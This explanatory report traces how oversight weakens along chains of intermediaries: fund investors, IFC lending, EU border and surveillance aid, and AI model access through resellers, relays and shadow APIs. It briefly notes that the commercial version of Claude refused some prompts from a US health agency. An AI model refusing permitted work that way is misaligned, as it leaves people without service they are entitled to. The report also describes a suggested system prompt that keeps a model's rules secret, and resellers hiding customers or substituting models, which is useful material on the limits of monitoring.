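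Investors in Novalpina's fund, which was not a Delaware partnership, voted by 99.6% to remove its manager. *Removing a fund's manager*, a note for investors by the law firm CMS Holborn Asia, reports the vote and explains why such removals are extremely rare. A fund's contract usually lets a majority remove the manager for "cause", but cause means something like fraud, insolvency or gross negligence, and a court or arbitrator generally has to confirm it. Investors who want to remove a manager without cause must have negotiated that right beforehand and will probably need a large majority. They typically pay up to two years' management fees in compensation and let the manager keep most or all of its share of the profits.

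Removing Novalpina may have cost more. Novalpina (2022), answering a press release from its successor, said that its 2017 contract allowed removal without cause only if someone first bought out its own investment and paid its share of profits, both at an independent valuation. It and its affiliates had committed close to €80 million. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it shows how a term that few people think about at signing can determine whether investors can afford to act later.

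Limited partners could therefore act against Novalpina, but the power they used was crude, because it replaced the manager of the fund's whole portfolio and left the fund still owning NSO. Many funds also have an advisory committee of limited partners, which hears about conflicts of interest and votes on some decisions. ILPA, the trade association for limited partners, warns that a committee of only the largest investors may lack a range of perspectives. A pension fund that invests through a fund of funds cannot expect a seat on a venture fund's committee, since it isn't one of the venture fund's partners.

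Investors can therefore act most easily before they sign. Amnesty suggests that private equity investors write criteria into the fund's strategy that limit its exposure to surveillance companies unless the investors explicitly approve it first. Oregon could have asked for such criteria in 2017 without knowing that NSO was for sale.

An investor that learns a company's name can look it up in public databases. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hidden risk is the most expensive*, a January 2026 guide for investors, points to several, including Mythical Beasts, the Atlantic Council's map of spyware companies and their investors. The companies themselves provide less information, and 80% of the 41 surveillance companies the centre reviewed in March 2025 had no public human rights policy. A policy proves little about conduct, but it is easy to write, so the lack of one is a poor sign.

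### What better reporting can do

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private business, puts money into banks and funds, which then finance companies and construction projects. For more than a decade, the IFC has argued with its own ombudsman about how much it can know about what they finance. The dispute is not specifically about AI, but few other investors have had an official investigator repeatedly examine their files on intermediaries.

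The ombudsman, known as CAO, published its first audit in February 2013. It examined 188 investments in 63 clients, about a tenth of the IFC's portfolio of financial intermediaries. CAO's *Multi-Regional*, its summary of the case, says that the IFC had followed its own procedures in most of these investments. The procedures required each client to set up a system for managing environmental and social risks, but the IFC had no way to find out whether these systems prevented harm.

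In its own assessment, the ombudsman's panel found worse results further down the chain. *IFC oblivious to impact of lending to financial sector* (Bretton Woods Project, 2013) reports that about 30% of investments showed no improvement in environmental and social performance at the bank or fund itself, and about 60% showed none at the businesses it financed. For parts of the sample, the IFC knew only totals collected by its client, based mainly on loan size. *World Bank Audit Questions Transparency of IFC Lending* (2013) quotes the auditors asking why the IFC had not required outside verification of how clients used the money.

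In its first answer, the IFC conceded "scope for improvement", according to IISD, an environmental policy institute. It was less conciliatory in 2017, when the ombudsman concluded in a third follow-up that the IFC still generally had no basis for judging whether its clients complied. IFC (2017) replied that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that the ombudsman was applying its own standards instead of those the IFC's board had approved. The ombudsman had rated supervision satisfactory for 13 of 35 investments, or 37%, whereas the World Bank's internal evaluators had put the success rate at 89% or more. Both sets of ratings measure how well the IFC did its work, so neither shows how people living near the projects fared.

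The last follow-up, CAO (2025), reviewed 25 more recent investments and closed the case. The sample deliberately included many risky investments, so the counts don't describe the whole portfolio. By then the IFC had 30 full-time environmental and social specialists for its intermediaries, up from two and a half in 2006, and more than 1,000 active investments of this kind. Supervision had improved, but in most cases where the IFC's full standards applied, it still didn't keep enough information about what was happening at the projects its clients financed.

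Private equity funds were the exception. The IFC usually had the right to read a fund's checks on its first three investments, and on every investment in the highest risk category, before the fund put money in. The funds also reported on each company. The sample included only three such funds, but the comparison with banks is useful because both are one link away from the IFC. The IFC could see more of what the funds invested in because its contracts gave it the right to that information.

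The same was true among banks. Since 2017 the IFC has increasingly made loans that a bank may use only for a stated purpose, such as lending to small businesses. Banks reported each transaction for climate projects, so the IFC could trace that money, but they reported only totals for small businesses, which gave the IFC no adequate way to check how the money was used. The ombudsman found no bank that had explicitly used the money for something else, though totals would seldom reveal such use.

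Restricting a loan to one purpose can still free up money for another, and better reports cannot prevent this. A bank that receives $75 million for small businesses can move $75 million of its own money from small businesses to mining, and every report it files will be accurate. The ombudsman found an extreme form of this in loans that also count towards the reserves a bank must hold against losses. Such a loan supports the whole bank, but the IFC checks only the part it has named. A venture fund that promises to keep one pension fund's money out of surveillance companies is in much the same position.

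### A law that looks through funds

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, gives limited partners a reason to ask for such a promise. It bans some American investments in Chinese companies working on certain semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI, and requires investors to report others. Whether an AI investment is banned or must be reported depends partly on how much computing power was used to train the system and partly on the system's intended use, including military use and mass surveillance.

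The rule applies directly to an American venture fund. It also applies to an American pension fund that becomes a limited partner in a foreign fund, including a foreign fund of funds, if two conditions are met. The pension fund must know or have reason to know when it invests that the foreign fund will probably put money into Chinese companies in those fields, and the foreign fund must then make a restricted deal. A limited partner therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

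A limited partner is exempt if it has committed no more than $2 million, or if it has a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its capital for restricted deals. The $2 million limit applies to the whole commitment, not the share that reaches a particular company. The hypothetical pension fund committed $100 million, so it would be far above the limit even though only $200,000 went to the facial recognition company, no matter how many intermediate funds divided the money.

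The assurance has the same gap as the right to opt out, because it covers only the capital of the investor that obtained it. A foreign fund can give the assurance to its American investors and still make the deal with its other investors' money. The rule is also about China, so it would not have kept Oregon's money out of NSO. In December 2025 Congress put outbound investment controls into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the regulations.

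## Aid delivered through implementing agencies

Donor governments seldom run the projects they fund. They give the money to an implementing agency, such as a UN body, another country's development agency, a charity or a private contractor, which often passes some of it on. Donors start with an advantage over a pension fund that invests through a fund of funds, because they usually know before they pay what the money is for and where it will be spent.

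Suppose a donor gives a UN agency €10 million to modernise a country's identity cards. The agency passes some of the grant to a local non-profit to do part of the work, an arrangement called a subaward. The non-profit trains registry clerks, buys fingerprint readers and a database from a technology company, and hands everything over to the interior ministry. Two years later, police start searching the database for people who attended a protest.

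### What each party checks

Each hand-off in this invented project comes with checks, but most of them stop once the ministry takes delivery:

| Hand-off | What someone usually checks | What may go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Donor to UN agency | The agency's financial controls and the project plan | Whether the plan changes later |
| UN agency to non-profit | Eligibility, risk of fraud, accounts and progress reports | Whether the system could serve other purposes |
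| Technology company to non-profit | Price, specifications and delivery | Who else will use the database |
| Non-profit to ministry | Signed receipts and attendance at training | What the ministry and the police do with the data |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grant Pass-Through Entity Oversight of Subrecipients* (2026), an organisation that passes on a US federal grant must assess each subrecipient's risk of fraud, read its financial and performance reports, and make sure it fixes the problems that auditors find. Any organisation that spends at least $1 million in federal awards in a year must have an audit. The government agency that made the grant has a direct legal relationship only with the first recipient, so it mostly oversees how that recipient monitors its subrecipients.

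Under the rules, a subrecipient makes decisions about the programme and answers for its results, while a contractor only provides goods or services. Nobody evaluates a contractor on whether the programme meets its goals, and public records of subawards leave out payments to contractors. In the identity card project, the company that built the database probably knows best what the database can do, but it would be the hardest party to find in the records.

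### Three kinds of examination

In a financial audit, accountants would check that the non-profit bought the readers it claimed for, kept the invoices and followed the grant's rules. In a performance audit, auditors would check whether the project achieved its aims at a reasonable cost, for example whether the readers work and more people now have identity cards. In a rights impact assessment, assessors would ask whom the database could hurt and how to prevent it. They have to do this before the handover, while the donor can still insist on limits to police searches or refuse to pay.

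A financial auditor would find no problem with the police searches, since every invoice would be in order. The searches might even improve the results of a performance audit if one of the project's aims was better policing.

Performance auditors sometimes look at rights, as the EU's auditors did in the case below. But they usually arrive years after the donor has paid out the money. By then they can judge whether the donor made a proper assessment, but it is too late to make one.

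### European money for surveillance and border control

In October 2015, at the height of that year's migration crisis, the EU set up an emergency trust fund for Africa. By the end of 2023 it had paid out €4.5 billion across 27 countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, managed the fund and signed contracts with UN agencies, charities and the development agencies of member states. Through the fund, Italy's interior ministry also ran a border management project in Libya, and Civipol, a company that works for the French interior ministry, worked on population registers in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire.

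In October 2021 Privacy International and five other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They said that one project had given the authorities in Niger surveillance drones, cameras and software, a wiretapping centre, and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones, and that another had given the Libyan authorities patrol boats and satellite radio equipment. The Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, issued in November 2022, attributes these lists to the complainants without confirming them. The Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents* (2022) adds plans for population registers in Mali, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea and Senegal. Senegal's plan included a national file of biometric identities.

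Neither the decision nor the later audit mentions AI. Software that matches fingerprints or faces often relies on machine learning, and drones and cameras may too, but neither document names the products. Anyone trying to trace an AI harm back to this fund would first have to identify the equipment.

The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked whether the Commission had properly informed itself of the risks. She did not rule on whether the EU should have supplied the technology. Her staff reviewed 20 projects and found only three whose planning documents named a concrete risk to human rights and proposed measures against it. In one of the others, the proposed measure was "assessing human rights risks".

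The Commission argued that no rule required it to make a separate assessment. Its specialists reviewed every proposal for respect for human rights, a committee of donors then had to approve it, and the Commission could suspend funding if abuses occurred. O'Reilly doubted that one short review session was enough, and the donors' committee might have as little as five working days to read a proposal. She also thought that suspension came too late and would probably not work for transfers of technology. A donor can't withhold funding for a wiretapping centre that it has already handed over, as it could for future salaries.

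The Commission had also told one complainant that once a project was over, the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used the tools it had received. In the hypothetical identity card project, that would leave no one with a mandate to monitor the police searches.

O'Reilly suggested that future trust fund proposals include a separate human rights assessment, with measures to reduce the risks. The suggestion did not bind the Commission, and it came 11 months after the fund stopped signing contracts for new operations, too late to affect how the fund chose its own projects. Privacy International and its partners had meanwhile also complained about Frontex, the EU's border agency, and about the EU's diplomatic service. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, the Ombudsman opened inquiries into both.

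### What the EU's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *The EU trust fund for Africa*, examined 16 of the fund's projects, including the Libyan border project, for which the Commission had paid about €43 million. The original plan said that Italian officers would monitor how Libyans used the equipment and that the project would vet the officials who benefited. The auditors saw too little evidence that either had happened since the project began in 2018.

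The auditors found few checks elsewhere. They read 58 reports that Commission staff had written after visiting projects, and only one showed that staff had checked whether the project might be doing harm. The implementers had written guidelines but showed the auditors no record of having applied them.

These findings concern missing checks and do not establish that abuse occurred. Outside consultants who had reviewed 130 projects since 2020 found unaddressed risks in only nine. But they review projects that are still running, so their figures provide little evidence about what happens to equipment after a project ends.

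The European Commission gave different answers about who was responsible. It had told the Ombudsman that national governments had the main responsibility for respecting human rights. In its replies to the audit, also titled *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024), it said that implementing partners were responsible, though it also monitored them through outside reviewers. Both answers could be right, since a ministry is responsible for its police and an implementer for its project. But the more the Commission relied on these other parties, the more it needed to know whether they were meeting those responsibilities.

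Plans also changed after approval. A border programme in Morocco and Tunisia began with support for six priority areas at sea. In 2020 the Commission added €10 million to the Tunisian part for a surveillance system covering the whole coastline. Under the fund's rules this did not count as a significant change, so the Commission did not have to inform the donors' committee. The implementer cancelled the tender in 2023 after realising that it could not finish the system before the fund expired.

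Libya came closest to having a real check on end use. From September 2020 the Commission paid an outside firm to monitor human rights there. The firm wrote 27 monthly reports, noting that Libyan coastal authorities did not always respond to emergencies at sea and that aid meant for migrants had gone missing.

But the Commission had no procedure for following up the reports. Some of its staff did not know exactly where the EU's projects in Libya were, so they could not tell whether an incident involved equipment the EU had paid for. The implementers might have known, but the Commission did not give them the monthly reports, only five reports on particular themes. Monitoring then lapsed for nine months before a second contract began.

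The auditors themselves had trouble tracing the equipment. The Libyan authorities refused them access to the detention centres the fund had supported. Some of these centres had closed, and the agency that ran them could not say who now controlled the buildings. In Tripoli, the auditors found that containers delivered in December 2021 for a sea rescue coordination centre were still locked and unused. Five implementers failed to provide all the invoices, attendance lists or beneficiary names the auditors asked for, affecting half the projects in the sample.

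Information got lost inside the Commission too. In a confidential survey, ten programme officers said they had reported alleged human rights violations to colleagues, but headquarters had a record of only one. The Commission explained that staff shared allegations only with those who needed to know, to protect confidentiality. Confidentiality is a fair reason to restrict access to a register, but the Commission had no common register.

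Better information would not necessarily have changed what the Commission did. It had told the auditors about some situations in which it would suspend activities in Libya, and they found clear indications that one had occurred. The Commission suspended nothing, arguing that its support had to continue in order to save lives and relieve migrants' suffering. In this position, a donor that leaves may hurt the people it is trying to protect, while one that stays may strengthen those who mistreat them. The auditors did not say which was worse, but they asked the Commission to record its reasons for continuing or suspending support so that others could examine the choice.

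The Commission accepted all the auditors' recommendations, most with a deadline of the end of 2025. It agreed to write down how staff should report and follow up allegations. It also agreed to look for ways to get lists of equipment and its location from implementers, within the limits of data protection law and its agreements with each partner. The equipment lists would matter most for tracing, because monitors could compare them with what they see.

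### Following money past the first recipient

Anyone can look up US federal grants on USAspending.gov. Organisations that pass on grants must report each subaward of $30,000 or more, with some exemptions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tested about six million of these subaward records. The records cover all kinds of federal grants, so they are better evidence about the reporting system than about aid abroad.

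GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023) reports that about a quarter of subaward records looked like duplicates and that recipients had filed more than 2.4 million records late. One subaward was listed at a quintillion dollars, and five others were listed at more than US GDP for the year of the award. In some records the amount matched the subaward's identification number, probably because someone had typed the number into the wrong box. The system had few checks to catch such mistakes, and the agency running it said it had no authority to correct them.

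Missing records are harder to spot than errors of this size, because an investigator may not know there is anything to look for. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) testified for GAO about two programmes that fund research by small businesses. GAO estimated that about 70% of their second-phase awards involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any subaward information on the website. Some of the payments may have been too small to report, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

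GAO's *Grants Management* (2025) looked at 3,680 problems auditors had found at organisations passing on federal grants. In 36% of cases, the main problem was a failure to report subawards, to monitor subrecipients, or to check that they were eligible. Because this is a share of problems, it doesn't show how many organisations had them. In one audit, more than half of a sample of 96 subawards, worth over $130 million, were missing from the reporting system. The most common cause that GAO could identify was weak internal controls, but in at least 99 of the 517 reporting failures, the organisation did not know or understand the rules.

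GAO reported in April 2023 that these gaps made the subaward data too unreliable for it to definitively identify the awards that had gone to certain organisations in China. Even perfect records would stop at the first subaward, because the reporting duty does not cover money the subrecipient passes on.

The EU has trouble establishing what kind of organisation received its money. Wahl (2025), in *ECA*, summarises an audit of EU grants to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) within Europe, which officially came to €7.4 billion between 2021 and 2023. The European Court of Auditors (2025) concluded that there was no reliable overview of this funding, partly because the Commission, its partners and member states defined NGOs differently. Brussels Signal's *European Court of Auditors slams EU over lack of transparency* (2025) describes a large research institute that was classed as an NGO although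 its governing body consisted only of government representatives. The Commission had also reported €1.36 billion for youth and education programmes as NGO funding, although the money had gone to several kinds of implementing partners.

Researchers met the same obstacle in Haiti. After the January 2010 earthquake, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) channelled much of its relief and reconstruction funding through American contractors and charities. In *Breaking Open the Black Box* (2013), Jake Johnston and Alexander Main of the Center for Economic and Policy Research found that less than 1% of the agency's awards had gone directly to Haitian organisations. Haitians may have received much more through subawards, but the public records contained too little information about subawards to tell.

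### Delivery chain maps and linked identifiers

Britain's Department for International Development, which became part of the Foreign Office in 2020, tried to solve this with delivery chain maps. Programme staff and their main partner listed every organisation between the department and the people the programme was meant to help. They recorded what each one did and how much money it received, noted the main risks at each hand-off, and revised the map when a partner changed. The department's contracts required suppliers to keep a current record of the organisations below them in the chain, including any that received equipment instead of money.

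That last requirement is useful for tracing technology. In the identity card project, it would include the interior ministry on the map even though the ministry received none of the grant. The police would appear only if someone asked who else would use the database. The requirement became a standard part of British aid contracts, but the maps are working documents that outsiders rarely see, so it is hard to judge how many programmes have a complete one.

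The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a voluntary scheme launched in 2008, makes the links public instead. Each organisation publishes its projects in a common format and gives each one a unique identifier. Say the donor publishes the identity card grant as D-100. The UN agency publishes its project as U-7 and cites D-100 as the source in its record of incoming money. The non-profit publishes its part as N-3 and cites U-7. A computer can then join the three records without anyone asking the organisations for their files.

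If the UN agency leaves out the reference to D-100, the chain of records breaks, even though all three organisations have published their data. If it pools the grant with money from 19 other donors, it can cite all 20 sources, but nobody can tell whose money bought the fingerprint readers.

More than a thousand organisations have published data through IATI. Most do so voluntarily, though since 2016 the Netherlands has required most partners receiving larger grants to publish, and Britain has made similar demands of charities it funds. But the fields that link one project to another are optional, and the ministries and police forces that receive equipment seldom publish anything. Organisations may also withhold details for security reasons, so border and surveillance projects are among the most likely to have gaps in their data.

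Such systems also depend on people to run them, as the closure of USAID showed. In February 2025, after the new US administration froze foreign aid and sent most of USAID's staff home, the agency's inspector general warned that the controls on humanitarian aid had largely stopped working. These controls included vetting partners for links to terrorism and sending outside monitors to visit projects. The White House dismissed the inspector general the next day. On 1 July USAID stopped running aid programmes, and the State Department took over those that remained.

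The subaward records survived because the Treasury runs the spending website, but many of the officials who could have explained them have left. American rules generally require grant recipients to keep their files for only three years after their final report, so from 2028 recipients could start discarding the supporting papers for many programmes that ended in 2025. The government's inventory of its programmes won't replace those papers, since it still left out foreign assistance when Arkin testified in March 2026.

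### Where the money trail ends

According to the EU's auditors, the Commission had paid €27,279,629 for the first phase of the Libyan border project and €15,632,088 for the second by December 2023. With complete maps and linked identifiers, an investigator could also identify every organisation that handled the money, down to the workshop that repaired boats for Libya's coastal police, but none of these records would show what a crew did with a boat on a particular night.

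To find that out, the monitors in Libya would have needed a list of the boats, vehicles and other equipment, with serial numbers and last known locations. The Commission would also have needed someone assigned to check the monitors' reports against that list. It was already paying for the monitors, and the implementers should have known what they had delivered.

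## Access to AI models sold through resellers

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can monitor how the model is used, because every request passes through those machines. But many requests come through an API reseller, a business that sells access to a model someone else runs, with or without the developer's permission. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel one program uses to send requests to another.) The company running the model then sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's.

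### The path of one request

Suppose a caseworker in the invented housing example wants a fraud score for a tenant's claim. She opens the file and clicks a button. The software firm's program copies the text of the file, adds the firm's instructions for scoring it, and attaches a key, which is a long password that identifies the firm's account. The cloud marketplace checks the key, charges the account and runs the developer's model. The model's answer goes back to the firm's program, which reduces it to a number, and the caseworker sees a score of 87.

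The firm could also have bought access from an aggregator, a service that offers many developers' models through a single account. The aggregator forwards each request to the company that runs the chosen model, usually using the aggregator's own key. That company then bills the aggregator and may never learn that the software firm exists.

| Party | Identity of the end user | Prompt | Output | Purpose |
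|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Knows it | Sees the file but not the firm's instructions | Sees only the number | Knows it |
| Software firm | Knows the agency, and perhaps the caseworker's login | Sees the file and its own instructions | Sees the full answer | Knows what the agency said when it bought the tool |
| Aggregator, if there is one | Knows only the software firm | Handles it and may keep a copy | Handles it and may keep a copy | Can guess from the text |
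| Marketplace | Knows only the software firm or the aggregator | Handles it, with limits on which staff may read it | Handles it, with the same limits | Knows what its customer declared, if anything |
| Developer, if the marketplace runs the model | Usually knows nothing | Usually sees nothing | Usually sees nothing | Knows at most what the marketplace passes on |
| Developer, if it runs the model itself | Knows which account sent the request | Handles it, and may flag it | Handles it, and may flag it | Can guess from the text |

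A developer can learn a lot from the text of a request. If it read the caseworker's request, it would find a housing file and an instruction to look for fraud, but it wouldn't know whether anyone at the agency checks a score before stopping a tenant's payments.

How much a developer can see also depends on the marketplace's terms. As of 2025, Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its marketplace for models, that it did not store their prompts or the models' answers by default, and that the models' developers had no access to either. Customers could switch on logging and keep the records in their own accounts. Microsoft promised customers of its Azure service that OpenAI could not see what they sent to OpenAI's models. Microsoft ran its own checks for abuse, and its staff could read flagged text unless the customer had an exemption.

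There are good reasons for such terms, since the tenant's file is confidential and neither she nor the agency would want several more companies reading it. But the terms leave the developer dependent on the marketplace to notice misuse, and a full log of the scoring tool's requests exists only if the software firm chose to keep one. Anthropic obtained a little more information from Bedrock's customers by requiring them to describe their intended use before they first used its models. Such a description covers a customer's plans at sign-up, and if the customer sells software to others, it may cover very little of what those buyers later do.

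### Stacked instructions

The instructions that the software firm adds are a system prompt, text that tells the model how to behave and takes precedence over what the user types. A system prompt can have several layers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's developer writes the first layer and the companies that build on the model add their own, usually without seeing anyone else's. The end user sees none of them. Depending on the chain, there may be no party that knows all the instructions behind an answer.

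Users can't reliably learn a model's rules by asking it. Microsoft has suggested a system prompt for its Azure customers that tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are confidential. If a model does answer, the user has no way to check that the answer is accurate.

The layers matter because the effect of information on a model can depend on where it appears. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six models described people with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. In a second experiment, the models ranked groups to allocate resources in 40 scenarios, and placing the information in the system prompt could again move the rankings further from the baseline. The models date from 2025 or earlier,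 so the size of these effects may have changed since.

In the housing example, the software firm might write "the applicant files in translation" into its system prompt so that the model makes allowances. If this instead made the model rate the applicant worse, the caseworker could not tell, because she would see the same file and a slightly higher number. The tenant's lawyer would need both the firm's and the developer's system prompts from the day the model rated the applicant, and companies change these texts often.

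### Claude in a military operation

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir, whose software the Pentagon uses widely. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) recounts that report and notes that Claude's exact function in the operation is still undisclosed.

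This was authorised resale. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a national security version through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms for these partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. No public evidence shows that the operation in Venezuela broke either ban.

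The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model or enforce its bans on certain uses by technical means. A system in the national security version scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

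In early 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the executive meant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

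Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports stating that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation. Those reports and Amodei's statement could both be accurate if the executive asked a question and somebody further down the chain took it as an objection. The court did not name the operation, and the public record doesn't show exactly what the executive said to whom. The order in which people learned of the use is clearer. The military and its contractor were in a position to know from the start, Anthropic had to ask, and the public found out from a newspaper more than a month later.

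The episode became part of a larger dispute. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, and in March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, excluded the company as a supply chain risk. In August the California court ruled that an exclusion under one law was illegal. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under another law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November.

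The appeals court's reasoning shows that the customer at the end of a chain can have trouble finding out how its suppliers use a model. The judges accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic to avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. Removing the model from every system was simpler than finding out where it was used and what for.

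The ruling may also discourage developers from asking questions. The majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, but Michael also cited the executive's question, so another developer might conclude that it is safer not to know. Not asking for that reason would be the kind of deliberate ignorance that Thompson does not accept as an excuse.

Palantir kept its business relationships with both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). By November, he said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and that he did not regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

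Anthropic did learn of a customer's problem through another of its chains. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Customers have a reason to complain when their prompts fail, but nobody in the chain has a reason to tell the developer about a harmful use that works as intended.

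### Relays that hide the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow sales of their models in China, but resellers sell access there. *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an article in The Information, cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. The programmer Willison (2026) explains that customers want lower prices and a way around regional restrictions, and that some want to collect a model's answers as training data.

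Many of these sellers use relays, servers that pool accounts with AI companies and give customers keys of their own. In September 2026, researchers at Team Cymru, a company that tracks internet threats, announced that they had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning. Their count later passed 80,000. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes their findings. The count may have risen partly because the search ran longer, so it does not show that the number of relays grew sevenfold. It also does not show how many customers use relays, since one relay may serve a single office and another thousands of strangers.

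The AI company sees only the relay, which conceals who the customers are and where they live. Team Cymru could follow the traffic but not read it. It saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one cluster of 304 relays on American servers and upload about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded.

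Such lopsided traffic could come from large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. It could also have other causes, and the researchers could not tell which without seeing the prompts. Anthropic could see the prompts but not who sent them. To link the prompts to their senders, somebody would have to combine Team Cymru's records with Anthropic's, and Team Cymru has given the affected companies the relays' addresses.

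The relay's operator may already have records of both the users and their prompts. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer, and the latest version can manage users, bill each one separately and audit their prompts. A relay's operator can therefore have better evidence about an end use than the AI company does. But the operator has little reason to share it with a company whose terms it is breaking, and anyone seeking the evidence would first have to identify the operator.

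### The buyer loses sight of the source

Customers of unauthorised resellers can't be sure which model they are paying for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that sell access to commercial models on their own credentials, including in places where the developer does not sell, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, of which 21 used at least one shadow API. By tracing the shadow APIs' addresses to other projects, they identified 17 services in 187 academic papers.

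The researchers then tested three of the shadow APIs, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's official service. The models that the three shadow APIs sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% correctly.

An unstable service can also make answers worse, so a low score alone does not prove that a seller swapped the model. To check for substitution, the researchers used fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. They tested eight models on each of the three services. Of these 24 combinations, 11 failed the test and three more differed substantially from the official model. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they don't extend the results to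 the 14 services they did not test.

A substitution would send an investigator to the wrong developer. If a clinic's app gave a patient dangerous advice, and the app's maker had bought what it believed was Gemini from a shadow API, the maker would name Google in good faith. Google would find no record of the request because it never received one, and only the reseller would know which model had answered.

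Finding the reseller could be hard too. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Sellers can also change the model behind a service without notice, so a buyer who tests it learns little about how it will perform later.

Authorised channels can prevent much of this by publishing where they send requests and which company is responsible for them. Zhang and colleagues left out Azure and the aggregator OpenRouter for this reason. When the route is documented, an investigator at least knows which company to ask next.

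### What developers check

One way developers can find out who is behind an account is to check who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not sell, such as China. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to trace ownership through every layer of holding company. The Atlantic Council found in its work on spyware that money crossing borders makes the real owners hard to trace, and it expects the same difficulty with AI.

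Developers also check identity documents selectively. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its most advanced models. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for one person to hold many accounts, but the check identifies only the person behind an account, not the customers that person serves.

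OpenAI recommends that companies building on its models attach a code to each request that stands for the individual user, and Anthropic has a similar optional field. The company sending the request makes the code by hashing the user's email address, a calculation that turns it into a string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, but nobody can simply reverse the calculation.

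In the housing example, each request from the caseworker would carry the same string. If her requests broke the rules, whoever ran the model could block her without blocking the rest of the agency's staff. An investigator could also take the string to the software firm, which could hash its users' addresses to find the match, without the developer needing to know her name.

The method depends on the intermediary's honesty. A relay can give all its customers the same string, or give one customer a new string every hour. The method also requires any aggregator between the software firm and the model to pass the string on. Two firms that hash differently will produce different strings for the same person, so a developer can't necessarily tell that someone it blocked in one app has reappeared in another.

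When these checks fail, the developer can suspend the account. OpenAI warns that using or reselling its API from unsupported countries may lead to suspension. Suspending a reseller's account can cut off harmless customers along with harmful ones. Harmless customers lost access on a much larger scale in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former government lawyer, calls such controls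 unprecedented.

### Whether to pursue the resellers

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) published *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They argue that resellers illegally sell China access to American AI models, and that the US government should use the tools it already has to act against them. They point out that the resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through WeChat and Alipay.

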